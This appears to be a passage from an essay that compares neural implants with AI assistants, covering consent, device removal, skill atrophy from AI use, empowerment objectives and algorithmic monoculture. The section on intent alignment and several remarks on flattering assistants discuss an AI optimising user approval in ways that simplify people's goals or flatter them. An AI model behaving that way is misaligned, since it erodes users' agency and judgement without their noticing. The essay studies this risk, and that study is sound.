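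In February 2025 Medtronic (2025) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, which the company called the world's first. The main trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. The trial evaluated 40 people in a mode with two thresholds and 35 in a mode with one. The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports that 30 people tried both, so only about 45 of the 68 reached this stage. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* explains that people left the trial if their brain signal was too weak or too noisy, or if neither mode suited them.

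The trial mainly tested whether adaptive stimulation was not much worse than continuous stimulation. Participants met the goal if their daily hours of well-controlled symptoms, without troublesome involuntary movements, fell by less than two. The trial required only half of participants to meet it, and 91% did with two thresholds and 79% with one. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact. HMP Global Learning Network quotes them as reporting that more than two thirds of participants preferred adaptive stimulation to their old settings. Participants knew when they had switched, so their expectations may have influenced them.

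An adaptive device for Parkinson's disease is meant to treat movement, so any effect on mood is a side effect, but a psychiatric device is meant to change mood. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression* describes an experimental device that interrupted brain activity linked to one woman's low mood. Whoever sets the threshold on such a device has to decide how much sadness counts as a symptom.

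### The Dutch patient

Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose stimulator had made him manic three years after he received it. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer move well enough to leave his bed. No setting preserved both his judgement and his mobility. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

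He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and the stimulation off, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent to decide while it was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the stimulator manipulated him, because he couldn't weigh an electric current as he could an argument. But few people would say that his doctors manipulated him by turning it back on, because he had agreed to it with a clear mind and they were acting for his benefit. Consent seems to explain much of this judgment, although the definition doesn't mention it.

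The doctors let the man decide with the stimulation off because he could understand the decision in that state. That is a better reason than that the unstimulated state came first, since an earlier self can be ignorant or ill. He wasn't neutral, because he was bedridden when he chose, but he could compare the two lives, which he apparently could not do while manic.

Agreeing to the stimulation also didn't mean he endorsed everything he would want while manic, such as spending money he didn't have. Similarly, a user can decide to keep an assistant because it helps her work without accepting every opinion she forms while using it.

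Under one test, influence is acceptable if the resulting change meets the person's earlier standards and they still approve once they know how it came about. The Dutch patient's arrangement meets the first condition. It is unclear whether it meets the second, because his approval while manic would carry little weight and his disapproval might not carry much either. When a device impairs the judgement its user would need to review it, a decision the user made beforehand, while competent, may be the best available substitute for that review.

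### Patients who wanted to keep a device

Two other patients made their choices while the device was running. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, describe a woman who received a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). It didn't help her OCD, but it made her evidently happier, and she asked to keep the stimulation. The treatment would count as a failure if judged by her original aim and a success if judged by her later approval.

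Her approval is weak evidence if the stimulation produced it directly, as it might have by making her pleased with everything. Her approval is stronger evidence if she could still say what was wrong with her life and had reasons for preferring it with the stimulation. Doctors could turn the stimulator off for a while and ask her again, although someone who feels miserable without it is not obviously a more reliable judge.

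The other woman had a stimulator for depression. According to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she came to feel detached from herself and became suicidal after the surgery. Her doctors wanted to remove the device, but she refused because she thought she hadn't yet had a chance to benefit from it. They told her she wasn't competent to decide. She wrote long emails to the philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who found them coherent and rational. Being changed by a device doesn't by itself make someone incompetent, so her doctors needed evidence about her reasoning as well as her implant.

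### Feeling estranged or restored

Some people feel unlike themselves after stimulation. The same article describes a 2006 French study in which, two years after otherwise successful surgery, 65% of patients had been through a marriage or relationship breakdown and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One felt like an "electronic doll". The patients' intellect hadn't declined, and they were no more depressed or anxious than before. Gilbert suspected that some couples had built their lives around the illness and were no longer compatible without it. If so, getting better disrupted those relationships, and an equally effective drug might have done the same.

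Other patients feel restored. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan and colleagues collected the experiences of 18 people receiving stimulation for OCD. They point out that personality change is especially hard to define in psychiatric patients. Someone who no longer spends hours a day washing her hands has changed a great deal, but she may always have regarded the washing as an intrusion. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) argues that such changes can be part of recovery, because people whose obsessive thoughts subside can act more in line with their own desires.

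This is close to fidelity, since the device brings behaviour nearer to standards the person already held. It also shows why we can't tell a good device from a bad one by measuring how much someone has changed, since the recovered OCD patient and the manic Dutch patient might score equally high.

### The dispute over personality change

Gilbert, with Viaña and Ineichen, has also argued that ethicists' claims about personality change went beyond the first-hand research. Measurements of personality change conflict, even between studies by the same researchers. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016) describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%, and a second by the same team that found no change.

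Clinicians replied in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that Parkinson's disease and the side effects of its treatment can also change mood, personality and thinking. A patient who becomes impulsive after surgery might have become impulsive anyway. This strengthens the criticism in one respect, because comparing patients before and after surgery can't isolate the effect of the stimulation.

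Families nevertheless report changes that are hard to dismiss. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a few patients and carers described people becoming irritable, euphoric, selfish or withdrawn. One carer said that a man now cried at films, though he had never been like that before. Some changes disappeared within months, others lasted, and some exaggerated traits that had already appeared during the illness. But the publisher Taylor & Francis announced that research by Tobias Haeusermann and colleagues on patients' experiences of an approved closed-loop stimulator should ease some worries about such devices.

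In the Dutch case, the man's judgement came and went as his doctors changed the stimulator's settings, too quickly for his disease to explain it. The critics are probably right that nobody knows how often stimulation changes personality, but that doesn't cast much doubt on this case.

### The implant that Rita Leggett lost

A device can change someone without stimulating the brain. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had had epilepsy since birth, and one seizure broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. In 2010 she became one of 15 people to receive an experimental implant from the company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and an algorithm fitted to her seizures looked for signs of the next one. A handheld unit showed a red light about 15 minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take medication or get somewhere safe.

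The predictions worked well for three of the ten people who completed the trial, including Leggett. While she had the implant, she didn't have seizures. She told the magazine that she and the device "were calibrated together" and "became one".

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants. Four felt more confident or in control, one mostly ignored the device, and one felt that she had lost control and became depressed. Hannah Galvin, a participant who spoke to the magazine, also hated her implant. She had coped by treating her seizures as brief absences from her life, but the implant warned her constantly, because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. The warnings were true and nobody was manipulating her, but the warnings contradicted how she saw herself and she couldn't avoid them. An honest assistant that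 kept pointing out every flaw in its user's reasoning could also do harm, even if it was right each time.

In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money. Leggett's husband looked into a second mortgage so she could keep the implant, but without the company nobody would be there to deal with a flat battery or a broken wire. Vooijs and colleagues report that she eventually agreed to its removal and described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed a participant over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer* and found that the harm she felt after removal persisted. They consider the case possible evidence that removal infringed her rights.

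Accounts of what happened next differ. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, says that her seizures returned, but according to the magazine article, she no longer had them by the time of writing. Both could be true, since years had passed. She had learned to notice a "flip-floppy feeling" that comes before a seizure, and takes medication when she feels it. Before the implant, confusion after each seizure had made such signs hard to notice. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, an extender's benefit disappears when the extender is removed. She kept part of the benefit, so she seems to have learned something from the implant as well as being extended by it.

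### Who may remove part of a mind

Leggett agreed to the removal, but she had no workable alternative, so her agreement doesn't settle whether the removal was fair. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, explain that companies and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant after a trial unless the trial agreement creates one. They argue for such a duty because losing the implant harmed Leggett, whether or not it was part of her mind.

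Cassinadri later asked what should happen when a device that extends someone's mind also manipulates them. He proposed two layers of protection. The first protects the biological person from harmful influence, including the device's, and the second protects the device from tampering by outsiders. The first layer takes priority because the device has moral status only through its connection to the person.

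This avoids an awkward consequence of the extended mind thesis, that a manipulative AI could qualify for protection as part of its victim. But it requires a way to tell which devices deserve the second layer. Cassinadri suggests that the person must experience the device as part of themselves and be able to reflect on how well it serves their aims. Leggett meets the first condition, while participants who felt estranged by the same implant do not. On its own, that condition would also favour a flattering assistant that its user had come to love, so ruling out such an assistant depends mainly on the second condition.

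Consent given before a device is implanted may not settle whether it should later be removed. *Consent in flux* argues that a patient can validly agree to have a device removed at the end of a trial and later learn, by living with it, what they would lose without it. It proposes asking for consent again at intervals and letting people leave a research project without giving up the device.

Continued support is expensive, and Vooijs and colleagues describe a dispute over who should pay for it. If every trial had to promise care for life, some trials would never start. But withdrawing support can be dangerous. Two patients with Parkinson's disease developed a severe crisis after they couldn't afford emergency replacements for their stimulators. In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (2024), Okun, Marjenin and colleagues sought agreement on what counts as abandoning patients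 with these devices, hoping that a formal definition would make abandonment rarer.

### What carries over to AI

The medical cases suggest four safeguards for an AI that its user thinks with.

| Safeguard | In medicine | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask before surgery, and again once the patient knows what living with the device is like | Ask about memory and personalisation at the start, and again after some months |
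| Adjustable settings | Let the patient try different modes before choosing one | Let the user try a more and a less agreeable version for a month each |
| Follow-up | Have clinicians and family look for changes the patient may miss | Have someone other than the assistant check how the user's views and habits have changed |
| Continued support | Plan for repairs, batteries and the company's failure | Give notice before withdrawing a model, and let users take their stored notes elsewhere |

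Trying out settings is probably the easiest practice to copy. In the Parkinson's trial, people who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each without knowing which was which, and participants could then continue with the mode they selected. A developer could do this with two versions of an assistant. Because people often prefer flattery, the comparison would need to measure more than the user's preference, such as how well she judged her own plans.

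A right to continued support is harder to transfer to AI. It would have helped the people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but it could also oblige a developer to keep running a model that the developer believes is harming users. Cassinadri's order of priority puts protecting the person first, but it doesn't settle who decides when the person and the developer disagree about the harm. A doctor in that position can examine the patient, whereas a developer usually knows its users only through their conversations and ratings.

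The comparison is also limited because a stimulator is much simpler than a language model. Its target is the strength of one brain signal, and a doctor can read its thresholds off a screen, which nobody can do with a language model's tendencies. A stimulator can make a man reckless, but it has no language, so it can't persuade him that a particular investment is safe. Nor does it have a model of his beliefs or fears, so it can't work out which argument would stop him from turning down the stimulation. The harm it does may also be easier to see, because a family notices mania but might not notice that a relative's opinions had all moved slightly in the same direction.

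An assistant's user can read its advice, question it and reject it, which a patient can't do with an electrical current. She can also stop using it without surgery. But when the Dutch patient's doctors changed his stimulator settings, his earlier judgement came back and they could ask him what he wanted, whereas closing an assistant doesn't bring back the views its user held before she started talking to it.

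## Keeping the user able to think without the AI

Closing an assistant may not restore its user's abilities. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, a person who loses an extender loses at least the full benefit it provided. Suppose a student scores 60 on a maths test alone and 85 with an AI. If she scores 60 again once the AI is gone, she has lost only what it added, which is *ordinary dependence*. If she scores 50, her own ability has declined, which is *atrophy*.

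The student may also learn less than she would have without the AI, even if her score doesn't fall. If she would have reached 70 by practising alone for the same months, a score of 60 means that she missed 10 points of learning. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of skills that a learner already had. Researchers need the student's own earlier score to detect atrophy, but they need the scores of similar students who had no AI to detect missed learning.

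### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each, at a school in Turkey that places most students in classes at random. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

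During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In the table, each tool's score is the average for the classes without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI |
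|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students who used GPT Base scored about 5 points lower on the exam than students without AI, a 17% drop. Students who used GPT Tutor avoided this drop, but their much higher practice scores didn't carry over.

GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4, answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. But students did not do detectably worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problems. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students mainly used it as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers.

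The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they hadn't.

The comparison with other classes shows that students missed learning, not that they lost skills they already had. AI help can also increase learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains in mathematics were 17% for those who received help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% for those who received no help.

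### Ten minutes with an AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5, which sat in a sidebar and gave correct answers on request. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The other participants worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on the answers.

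| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI removed / never had AI | Skipped: AI removed / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI. The second experiment screened people before the AI was available, and the gap in solving shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

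People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Some of the gap may reflect practice, since the people without AI had just done 11 or 12 problems, while those with AI had often done none of the work. Some may also reflect less willingness to try. But skipping could explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if the people who had used AI would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

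In the second experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or months.

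Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people immediately, with no detectable loss of skill but no learning either.

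### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of possible atrophy comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

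The centres switched the AI on or off according to a random schedule of dates, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but a larger share were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. They had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when doctors do most of the looking.

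Two other figures make disuse an unlikely explanation. The doctors did almost as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period as in the first, so they were hardly out of practice. And even with the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. A change in patients or workload could lower both rates, and so could a habit of looking less carefully, which is closer to what the researchers suspect.

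Margondai and colleagues report another objection from critics, that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. They consider the study a first, contested sign of such a loss.

The evidence of forgetting is clearer over longer periods. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates that abilities decay about 25 times faster in some fields than in others, with flying among the slowest to decay and exam knowledge the fastest. But it treats the Turkish students' lower exam scores as a decline, when the students may have learned less in the first place, so its rates don't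 all measure the same thing.

### Making the user's power the objective

Some researchers want to train AI to preserve people's power to act instead of inferring what they want. *Empowerment*, a measure from 2005, is how much a person's choices can still affect what happens. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that their actions can carry about a later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

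The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among the actions. If she has eight actions that reliably lead to eight different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an assistant makes all eight lead to the same outcome, her empowerment is 0, even if she likes that outcome.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice. Its training works like this:

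1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely the words after the cut are.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80%, the next three words each have a probability of 95%, and the fourth has 30%. The first three together have a probability of about 86%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 26%, so the assistant stops after three.

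When a language model played the programmer, this training raised success on hard problems by an average of 192% over more conventional training on the same programs. Of 18 human programmers, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%).

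Ellis and colleagues expect the method to help with other writing too. For the rower's resignation letter, the assistant might write "I am resigning from my position because" and leave the reason to her, which would be good for fidelity. But if the assistant were confident that people resign to seek new challenges, it would write that reason instead.

The programmers first worked without an assistant, but the researchers didn't test them alone again afterwards. The objective counts what a person can do with the assistant available, so it doesn't require them to stay capable without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that assistant X gives its user 3 bits of empowerment when it is available and leaves her with 1 when it isn't, while assistant Y gives her 2.5 and leaves her with 2. X scores higher if the objective ignores the times when the assistant is unavailable. If X and Y are each available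 a fraction *p* of the time, her averages are 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 0.5*p*, so X is better only if *p* is above two thirds. An empowerment objective can therefore favour preserving the user's own abilities, but only if the designer includes outages, price rises and discontinued models among the futures it covers.

Counting outcomes also ignores whether they matter to anyone. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures how well a person can attain a wide range of possible goals, and combines this measure fairly across people. Other people have to count because helping one person can restrict another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user disempowered a bystander. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective helped the bystander in 52% of these layouts, but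 reduced the user's reward overall.

### The argument that intent alignment depletes agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that alignment to intent is not enough. They define agency as the future availability of goals that are good for a person and that the person can achieve. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intent-aligned AI picks the action that it expects its user to rate most highly, given what the user intends.
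2. Its actions also influence what the user will intend later.
3. People can feel in control without being in control, so they often fail to notice that they are losing agency, and their ratings don't penalise it.
4. Simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than complex ones.
5. An AI that optimises for those ratings will therefore tend to simplify people's goals, even if it isn't seeking power.

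They conclude that an AI should evaluate agency separately and add it to the score for satisfying the user's intent. In their formula, agency is the sum of the values of the user's available goals, after multiplying the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. Suppose three goals are worth 3 each, for a total of 9. An action that changes them to 8, 1 and 1 raises the unpenalized total to 10. With a penalty factor of 0.25, the two reduced goals count for only 0.25 each, so the total is 8.5 and the action counts as a loss of agency.

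The formula fails in the case where it matters most. If the action changes the values to 10, 0 and 0, the total is 10 whatever the penalty, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Subtracting a penalty for the value lost would fix this.

The argument is strongest at step 3. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less, so training on their approval would not have corrected the tool. Step 5 is weaker because an AI could also satisfy people by getting better at hard problems, and whether it is easier to simplify their goals instead depends on the training. Mitelut and colleagues are also mainly concerned with superhuman AI, which experiments on fractions can't test.

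They anticipate the reply that preserving agency is already implicit in what people intend. They answer that preserving agency must be a separate and primary goal, and that most safety research relies on human evaluators, who may not notice a loss of agency. This is a good objection to measuring intent by approval. It is weaker against Christiano's definition, since an AI trying to do what its user wants could look for losses she has missed.

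### Letting a skill go

A user may also reasonably choose to let a skill go. Someone who always carries a phone loses very little by forgetting long division. By Mitelut and colleagues' definition, her agency needn't decrease, because she can still reach the same goals. A rule that protected every skill would take away her choice of how to spend her effort.

Some skills are riskier to give up than others, including those a user needs to catch the AI's mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that people who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, so a child who gives up fractions also gives up options she doesn't yet understand. Other people may also depend on a user's skill. A pilot might gladly give up flying manually, but the passengers have an interest in the pilot keeping that skill. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to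 limit their use of autopilot so that they can fly safely when it fails.

If only the user depends on a skill, keeping it is mostly a preference that she would state if asked. An intent-aligned assistant could ask which skills she wants to keep, give hints for those and answer everything else directly. But asking her once isn't enough, because losing the skill can change her answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slower and harder, which makes people delegate more. If in January she wants to stay good at statistics and by June she no longer cares, the assistant can't tell from her words alone whether she has reconsidered or just lost patience with the work. Intent alignment can include the goal of keeping the skill, but the assistant needs her earlier answer and a measurement of what she can still do. For the pilot, even that isn't enough,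 because other people also depend on the pilot's skill.

### A test that a developer could run

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated help maintains or improves people's ability to do tasks without the AI. It would apply this strictly to a learning companion and only lightly to a scheduling assistant. For an assistant that people think with, a developer could run the test like this:

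1. Ask volunteers which abilities they want to keep, and test those abilities without AI.
2. Randomly give some of them the usual assistant and others a version that offers hints first. Have a third group wait for access.
3. After three months, test everyone without AI on new problems of the same difficulty. Warn them in advance and pay for correct answers, so that surprise and lack of effort affect the scores less.
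4. Before they see their scores, ask them how well they think they did.
5. Let them practise alone for a week and test them again.

If a person scores lower than they did on their first test and the waiting group shows no such drop, that suggests atrophy. Improving less than the waiting group suggests missed learning. If a week's practice restores the person's score, they were probably only rusty. Their guesses show whether they would have noticed the change without the test.

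Scores from ordinary use can't replace this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. Predictions based on how people performed while AI was available were too high for those who had used it and too low for those who hadn't.

A developer running this test would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 percentage points, like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

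## One AI model as part of millions of minds

Testing users one at a time can't show whether an assistant is making them think alike, however many users a developer tests. Otto's notebook doesn't raise this worry, because nobody else uses it. But a language model's developer trains one set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and uses it to serve millions of people. If an assistant is part of each user's mind, all those minds may have a part in common.

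### What belongs to each user

Whether they do depends on which part of the system counts.

| If this is part of the user's mind | Do users' minds overlap? | What if the developer replaces the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, every user has the same part | Everyone loses that part at once |
| The running conversation | No, though conversations may be alike | Little changes once the conversation is over |
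| Stored memory and settings | No, they are as separate as two notebooks | Nothing is lost if the new model can use them |

The model uses its weights to draft a letter or compare two jobs, so the weights are the natural candidate if the assistant extends a process, as the Tetris button does. But they also give the model many abilities that a given user never asks for. It would be odd to say that a plumber's mind includes the ability to write Finnish poetry because his assistant can. Stored notes are closest to Otto's notebook, but they do nothing until a model reads them. The conversation is where the user and the AI affect each other, but it may last only a few minutes.

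When someone searches Google, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues count only the information she can reach and take in, given her time, skills and device, as part of her System 0. They exclude the rest of what the algorithm computes. This suggests that a user's part of an assistant is what the model does with her conversation and her notes. Two users' parts are then separate, just as two people who read the same textbook have separate thoughts. But if the textbook contains a mistake, both readers may learn it. Similarly, the model's weights are a common cause of what millions of people think, whether or not their minds literally overlap.

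### Errors that don't average out

Suppose N people estimate what percentage of voters will support a proposal. Their errors average zero with a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

The square root of this is the typical error of the average. If individual errors are typically 10 points and a million people err independently, the high and low guesses nearly cancel, and the average is off by about 0.01 points. If r is 0.1 instead, the average is off by about 3.2 points, about the same as the average of ten people who err independently.

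Now suppose the million independent people start using the same assistant, which halves each person's error to 5 points but raises the correlation between their errors, r, to 0.1. The assistant helps each of them, but their average is now off by about 1.6 points, roughly 160 times as much as before. This matters wherever societies rely on people's mistakes cancelling out, as in elections and markets.

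But people's errors aren't really independent even without an assistant. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. The average of a large crowd's estimates is typically off by about σ√r, so an assistant that halves everyone's error still improves the average unless it makes r at least four times as large. If r was already 0.05, the average was off by 2.2 points before anyone used the assistant, and being off by 1.6 with it would be an improvement.

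### Whether people's ideas converge

Most studies measure how similar people's texts are, which is only a rough guide to r, since people can also agree because they are right. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which access to AI-generated ideas improved the ratings of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. The increase in similarity was small. On a 100-point scale, stories by people without AI had an average similarity of 90.0, which rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and by 0.7 with five (*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, 2025).

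Switching to another company's assistant may not give a user very different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Answers to unrelated requests had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a page about success.

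Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request already score about 0.7 for similarity when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. This doesn't account for all the sameness, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In a new test of 15 models, about 80% of metaphors for time used a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, so the figure doesn't show that models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

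In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave 644 people a similar task, asking them for metaphors about experiences such as sitting through a boring class. They ended the session of anyone who repeatedly switched browser tabs. Some people worked alone, some received five metaphors from GPT-4o that they could use, change or ignore, and others thought of their own metaphor and then received suggestions for explaining it. The table shows how close each group's metaphors were to that group's average, so a higher number means less variety.

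| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Ideas for the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Help explaining the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When the AI suggested ideas, both groups' metaphors became less varied, and the non-native speakers' metaphors were no longer detectably more varied. When it helped with explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, both kinds of help had made the texts more alike. Help with explanations had pushed the writers' wording towards a common style without much changing the variety of their ideas.

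Dong and Yakura also gave three models the same writers' backgrounds and asked the models to do the task. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI ideas. This supports the claim that models produce less varied work than people, at least for short metaphors.

Outside the laboratory, there is stronger evidence that language models make people's wording more alike than that they make people's thinking more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) warns that converging language doesn't by itself show that thought is converging, and that some apparent changes in human writing may come from AI text in the sample.

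The effect can also last after people stop using the AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people who had worked with ChatGPT lost their gain in creativity when they went back to working alone, but their ideas were still more alike a month later.

### When the better tool makes everyone worse off

In Dong and Yakura's experiment, independent raters judged metaphors more apt when the writers had received ideas from an AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept ideas that made the whole collection less varied. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show how choices like this can leave everyone worse off. *Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each rank the candidates for a job, either on their own or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire one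 person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose only one candidate is outstanding. In this invented example, a firm's own judgement ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. Any list that doesn't rank her first ranks her too low for the firm to hire her.

| What the firms use | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | One of them hires her |
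|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own judgement | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each is less likely to hire her than if both had used their own judgement, because when the algorithm misses her, both firms do.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of monoculture. Competing firms can profit by finding good people the algorithm misses, which limits the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. A single algorithm that combined many independent judgements could even outperform the separate judges. But someone would first have to collect those judgements,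 which gets harder if people have stopped forming them without AI.

Some of this reassurance doesn't carry over from hiring to thinking. Two firms can't hire the same person, so one of them has to look further down the list, but a million people can all adopt the same opinion.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about exploration. If a good option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it together, while separate groups each get their own chance to discover that it is good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share information fail to identify the better of two options more often than separate groups do. They add that a few people who ignore the recommendation, or who have unusual tastes, may be enough to prevent this.

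### A shared frame for thought

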